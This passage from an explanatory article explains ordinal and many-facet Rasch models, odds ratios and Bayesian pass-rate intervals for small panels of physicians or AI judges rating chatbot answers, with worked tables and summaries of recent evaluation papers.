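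A small panel is easiest to justify when the question is about those particular raters. If three physicians will review every answer before patients see it, the hospital wants to know what these three think, and it doesn't matter how other physicians differ from them. The rater variance then drops out of the formula. For 100 answers, the standard error falls from 0.30 to 0.07, and the only remaining uncertainty is how the same three would rate other answers. A paper can also use the smaller figure if it claims only that these three physicians rated the chatbot highly, not that physicians in general do.

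## Models that treat ratings as ordered categories

Most calculations for small panels treat a rating as a number with a bell-shaped error around it, although a rater can choose only one of five categories. Cumulative link models instead assume that a rater forms a judgement on a continuous scale and then reports the category it falls into. In the ordered probit model, these judgements follow a bell curve. Liddell and Kruschke recommend this model to avoid the errors that come from comparing means.

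### From a hidden judgement to five probabilities

Suppose a physician reads an answer and forms a private judgement of its accuracy. Four thresholds divide the scale of possible judgements into five ranges, one for each rating. If the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, a judgement of 0.8 falls between the last two, so she gives the answer a 4.

Judgements of a chatbot's answers vary around a hidden mean μ, here with an SD of 1. The probability of each rating is the share of the bell curve between two neighbouring thresholds:

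P(rating = *k*) = Φ(τ*k* − μ) − Φ(τ*k*−1 − μ),

where τ*k* is the threshold at the top of category *k* and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. A rating of 1 has no lower threshold, so its second term is 0. A rating of 5 has no upper threshold, so its first term is 1. For a hidden mean of 0.5, the probability of a 4 is Φ(1) − Φ(0) = 0.841 − 0.500, or 34.1%.

| Hidden mean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average rating |
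|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 24.2% | 38.3% | 24.2% | 6.7% | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 13.6% | 34.1% | 34.1% | 15.9% | 3.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 13.6% | 34.1% | 50.0% | 4.32 |
| 2.0 | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 6.1% | 24.2% | 69.1% | 4.62 |

Raising the hidden mean from 0 to 0.5 increases the average rating by 0.48. Raising it by the same amount from 1.5 to 2.0 increases the average by only 0.30, because many of the ratings are already 5s.

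In a real study the thresholds are unknown, so the software estimates them from the ratings. The hidden scale has no natural zero or unit, so the software usually sets one system's mean to 0 and its SD to 1. If 7% of that system's ratings are 1s, the lowest threshold is the point with 7% of the curve below it, about −1.5. If 2% are 2s, the next threshold is the point with 9% below it, about −1.3. The steps between categories can therefore differ in size. For a second system, the model keeps the same thresholds and shifts the whole curve by the single amount that best fits that system's shares of all five ratings.

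### Adding raters and outputs

The hidden mean can also depend on who is rating and what they are reading:

hidden mean = system effect + output effect − rater severity.

Suppose Dana rates chatbot 1's answers and Eli rates chatbot 2's. Both also rate the same older answers, and their ratings of these show that Dana is more lenient.

| Physician | Average for older answers | Average for the chatbot's answers | Difference in ratings | Difference on the hidden scale |
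|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana (chatbot 1) | 4.32 | 4.62 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Eli (chatbot 2) | 3.00 | 3.48 | 0.48 | 0.5 |

A researcher who subtracted each physician's average for the older answers would conclude that chatbot 2 was better. Under the ordered probit model with the thresholds from the first table, the two chatbots are equally good, because Dana had less room on the scale to show an improvement. This result depends on Dana's and Eli's thresholds having the same spacing. It also depends on the older answers, because without them a researcher could not tell with any model whether Dana was lenient or chatbot 1 was good.

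Models usually treat raters and outputs as random effects, meaning samples from larger groups. They assume that severity across all possible raters follows a bell curve and estimate its SD from the raters in the study. The severity estimate for a rater with few ratings moves towards the average, just as partial pooling moves the mean of an uncertain condition. Researchers can add another random effect to let raters differ in how strongly they prefer one system.

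Taylor and colleagues tested such models for a different purpose, calculating reference ratings of words and other items. They simulated 100 people who each rated 25 of 100 items, and tried five different spacings of the thresholds. Average ratings put the items in nearly the right order but distorted the distances between them unless the thresholds were evenly spaced. The ordinal model recovered the distances much better. Including rater effects helped most when raters differed more than the items did, and did no harm otherwise. Researchers who only want to rank items may therefore lose little by using averages, provided the same people rate everything.

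### How much power the ordinal model adds

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, compared an ordered probit model with a linear model, which treats the ratings as plain numbers. Both models had random effects for raters and texts. The researchers fitted ordinal models to six datasets of ratings of generated text and used the results to simulate new studies of two systems. Each simulated study had 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and 3 or 10 ratings per text. They simulated 100 studies for every combination of settings and counted how often each model found a significant difference between the systems.

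The ordinal model detected the difference more often than the linear model in every setting. With 50 texts, it had about as much power as the linear model with 100. Its advantage was largest when raters and texts varied a lot, and nearly disappeared in an additional setting with extremely low variance.

The gain matters in practice because real differences were often small. Of the 12 systems in the original datasets with an estimated difference, 9 had one smaller than three quarters of the distance between neighbouring thresholds. With 100 texts and three ratings of each, only the ordinal model had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, except in the low-variance setting.

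These results probably overstate the ordinal model's advantage in real studies. Howcroft and Rieser generated the ratings from an ordinal model, so the linear model was wrong by design. They also simulated no studies with equally good systems, so the results do not show how often either model finds a difference when there is none. The ordinal model's p-values came from a large-sample approximation, whereas the linear model's allowed for the limited numbers of raters and texts. Part of the ordinal model's extra power may therefore come from p-values that were too small, which would also produce more false alarms.

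The simulations also provide little evidence about small panels. Each simulated person rated only 25 texts, so even the smallest study, with 300 ratings, needed at least twelve people. Where each text had three ratings, the same three people did not rate every text.

### Many-facet Rasch models

Educational researchers often use a related model to compare essays marked by different examiners. The many-facet Rasch model, which dates from 1989, describes a rater's choice between two neighbouring categories:

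log(P(*k*) ÷ P(*k* − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold for *k*.

Quality is a property of the text, difficulty of the rating item and severity of the rater. An item is difficult if even good texts seldom get high ratings on it. Suppose a physician is equally likely to give an answer a 3 or a 4. If a colleague's severity is one unit higher, her odds of giving a 4 rather than a 3 are 0.37 instead of 1, so when she gives one of those two ratings, it is a 4 27% of the time.

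Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the model to compare nine AI models with people who had rated social media comments on ten items about hate speech. All nine AI models were less severe than the median human rater, which in this study means they called comments hateful more readily. An agreement coefficient alone would not have shown the direction of that difference.

The AI models' thresholds were also out of order on some items. If a rater prefers 3 to 2 only for texts with a quality above 1, but prefers 4 to 3 for any text with a quality above 0, then 3 is never the most likely rating. This happened on the violence item even though the AI models agreed well with one another (alpha = 0.76). Sachdeva and Boudol suggest merging neighbouring categories, as the survey's designers had already done for human raters on several items. Thresholds can also be out of order because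 few texts deserve a middling rating, so it is worth checking the number of ratings in each category before blaming the scale.

Reversing the order of the ten questions made most of the AI models more severe, and the change was significant for four of them. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half. Severity can therefore depend on the questionnaire as well as the rater.

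In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), Cong, Hahn and colleagues fitted separate many-facet models to human and AI ratings of 1,600 news summaries. The correlation between the two sets of quality estimates was only 0.37. Dropping the smaller AI judges raised the rank correlation to 0.41. Also dropping the online workers, which left three human experts, raised it to 0.69. Agreement therefore depended more on the choice of human raters than on the size of the AI judges.

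Cong and colleagues then measured how far individual ratings fell from the model's predictions. The model badly mispredicted people's ratings and AI judges' ratings on different summaries, even when the comparison included only the experts and the larger AI judges. AI ratings of consistency, meaning whether a summary fits the facts in its source, were especially hard to predict. The model may cause part of this error because it gives each summary a single quality score for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. It will predict badly for a fluent summary with a false claim, even if every judge rates fluency and consistency correctly.

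The standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes this as unrealistic and discusses versions that let consistency vary. A careless physician and a careful one can be equally severe, but the careful one's ratings contain more information. Estimating each rater's consistency takes more data, which a small panel may not provide.

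Other researchers use these models to correct AI judges. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) argue that collecting more ratings from a biased judge makes the result more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Their model combines ratings with comparisons between answers, and accounts for the judge's severity, the length and order of the answers, and the judge's preference for models from its own company. In data from GPT-4, the estimated company preference was large enough to raise a model's chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to 60%. Correcting for bias reversed the order of about one in ten pairs of systems.

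It is less clear that the corrected ranking is right, because the correction raised the scores of models from the favoured company, while removing favouritism should by itself have lowered them. Katoch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested on a large scale whether such corrected scores measure the intended quality.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses human ratings as the standard. Its ordered logit model, which replaces the bell curve with a similar logistic curve, assumes that people and an AI judge respond to the same hidden quality but have different thresholds. The model uses the probability that the AI judge gives to each score, which keeps information that a single score would lose. With a small set of human ratings, it predicted people's other ratings better than the AI judge's own scores did. But it has no severity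 term for individual people, so if only two strict physicians supplied the human ratings, it would learn to predict strict ratings.

### An odds ratio in plain words

Researchers who use ordinal models often report an odds ratio, which is harder to read than a difference between means. A recent example is *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), from Guide Labs, a company that trains language models to use a library of named concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues tested whether AI-written names described the concepts as well as names written by people. Eight raters saw lists of words associated with 34 concepts and rated how well each name fitted its list, from 1 to 5, without knowing whether a person or an AI model had written it.

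| | AI-written names | Human-written names |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 3.98 | 3.50 |
| Ratings of 4 or 5 | 79% | 63% |

The ordinal model gave an odds ratio of 2.38 in favour of the AI-written names, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 1.23 to 4.01. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds of a 4 or 5 are 79 ÷ 21, or 3.8, for the AI-written names and 63 ÷ 37, or 1.7, for the human-written names, which gives an odds ratio of 2.2. The model's figure is a little higher because it compares the names for the same rater and concept instead of pooling everyone's ratings.

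If a rater has a 50% chance of giving a human-written name at least a 4, that rater has about a 70% chance of doing the same for the AI-written name. The ends of the interval correspond to 55% and 80%. The AI-written names were 1.25 times as likely to get a high rating (79% versus 63%), not 2.38 times as likely. On the hidden scale, their advantage is about half an SD.

A linear model gave the AI-written names an advantage of 0.47 points, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.65. Both models favor the AI-written names, but the linear estimate looks much more certain, at about five standard errors from zero compared with just under three for the ordinal model. The ordinal model included an effect for each name, so it treated the 205 ratings of AI-written names as information about only 34 names. Madsen and colleagues do not list the effects in their linear model. If it had no effect for names, that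 probably explains its greater certainty better than its treatment of the ratings as numbers does.

### Where small panels run short of data

With a small panel, some categories are often empty. If no physician gives a 1 or a 2, the ratings contain no information about the threshold between them, and most software treats the item as having only three categories. The model can still compare the chatbots, but it cannot predict how often other physicians would give either chatbot a 1.

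If a system gets only the top rating, its hidden mean has no finite best estimate. Suppose all five physicians give a chatbot's answer a 5, and other data have already fixed the top threshold at 1.5. The probability of five 5s is 42% if the hidden mean is 2.5, 89% if it is 3.5, and 99% if it is 4.5. Every further increase in the mean fits the ratings better.

A Bayesian model solves this with a prior, which describes which values are plausible before anyone sees the ratings. The prior then largely determines the answer. Both priors below are bell curves centred on 0.

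| SD of the prior | Most probable hidden mean | Predicted share of 5s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 75% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 97% |

A hospital could defend either prior, but the two lead to very different predictions from the same five ratings. Researchers with a small panel should therefore state their priors and show the results under at least one reasonable alternative. Madsen and colleagues describe their Bayesian model in an appendix that gives no priors.

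Ordinal models also cannot make three raters representative of a larger group. However many outputs the raters score, the SD of their severities is estimated from only three people, so the estimate is imprecise and can even be zero. If three raters all rate the same ten outputs, with the rater variance of 0.25 and residual variance of 0.64 used earlier, a standard linear model would estimate the rater variance as zero in about 18% of studies. The model would then ignore real differences in severity, and its standard error would be too small. Ordinal models have the same weakness. A prior can keep the estimate above zero, but with three raters the result depends heavily on that prior.

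The researcher can instead estimate a fixed severity for each of the three raters. This avoids guessing how much other raters vary, but the conclusions apply only to those three.

Another difficulty is that the usual model assumes a chatbot has the same effect at every threshold. If the chatbot raises the odds of getting a 5, it must also raise the odds of avoiding a 1 by the same factor.

| | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 | Odds ratio for chatbot 2 |
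|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 2 or above | 98% | 90% | 0.18 |
| Rated 3 or above | 90% | 85% | 0.63 |
| Rated 4 or above | 50% | 70% | 2.3 |
| Rated 5 | 10% | 30% | 3.9 |

A model with a single odds ratio would estimate it at about 2 in favour of chatbot 2. That hides that chatbot 2 gets five times as many 1s, which may be the most important result for a hospital. More flexible models estimate a separate effect at each threshold. But with only five ratings of each chatbot, the expected number of 1s would be 0.1 for chatbot 1 and 0.5 for chatbot 2, so no model could reliably estimate the effect at the lowest threshold.

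The basic model also gives every system the same hidden SD. Taylor and colleagues show that a more flexible version can estimate separate SDs, even where the ends of the scale cut off most of the variation. In their simulations, items with a hidden SD of 8 had ratings with an SD of only 1.5 to 2. But the simulations had 25 ratings of each item and 100 raters, far more than most expert panels provide.

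### When simple counts serve better

An ordinal model is most useful when many people each rate a different but overlapping part of the material. In such a study, differences in rater severity would distort the averages, and there are enough raters to estimate how much severity varies. If five physicians have all rated both chatbots on the same questions, their severity is already balanced between the chatbots, so the model has less to correct.

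Howcroft and Rieser mention that a chi-squared test on the proportion of positive ratings may be enough when two systems differ greatly. The test assumes independent ratings, and the hospital's 100 ratings are not independent. The hospital could instead count the physicians who rate the first chatbot higher on average. If all five do, it could report "five out of five" without assuming anything about thresholds or bell curves.

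Counts can also have a Bayesian interval. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use this approach for AI systems that respond differently to the same prompt each time. They label each output as a pass or a fail, and use a prior that works like a few imaginary passes and fails added to the real ones. If *r* of *n* outputs pass, and the prior adds *a* passes and *b* fails, the estimated pass rate is

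(*a* + *r*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*).

The hospital can use the same formula for one answer by counting a rating of 4 or 5 as an acceptance.

| Imaginary acceptances and rejections | Estimate if 3 of 3 physicians accept | Estimate if 60 of 60 accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 88% | 99% |
| 1 and 1 | 80% | 98% |
| 2 and 2 | 71% | 97% |

The prior matters here too when there are only three physicians, but readers can see how much information it adds and recalculate the result with a different prior. In a large ordinal model, it is much harder to see how the priors on thresholds, severities and system effects combine.

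Kher and colleagues also calculate the uncertainty of the lowest pass rate among all prompts, so that an average doesn't hide one bad prompt. The equivalent for the hospital is the topic physicians accept least, which is children's doses. None of the five physicians accepted System A's answer on it. After adding one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary rejection, the 95% interval for the share of similar physicians who would accept the answer runs from 0.4% to 46%, and the probability that fewer than half would accept it is 98%. Neither figure accounts for the hospital having picked this topic because of its low ratings.
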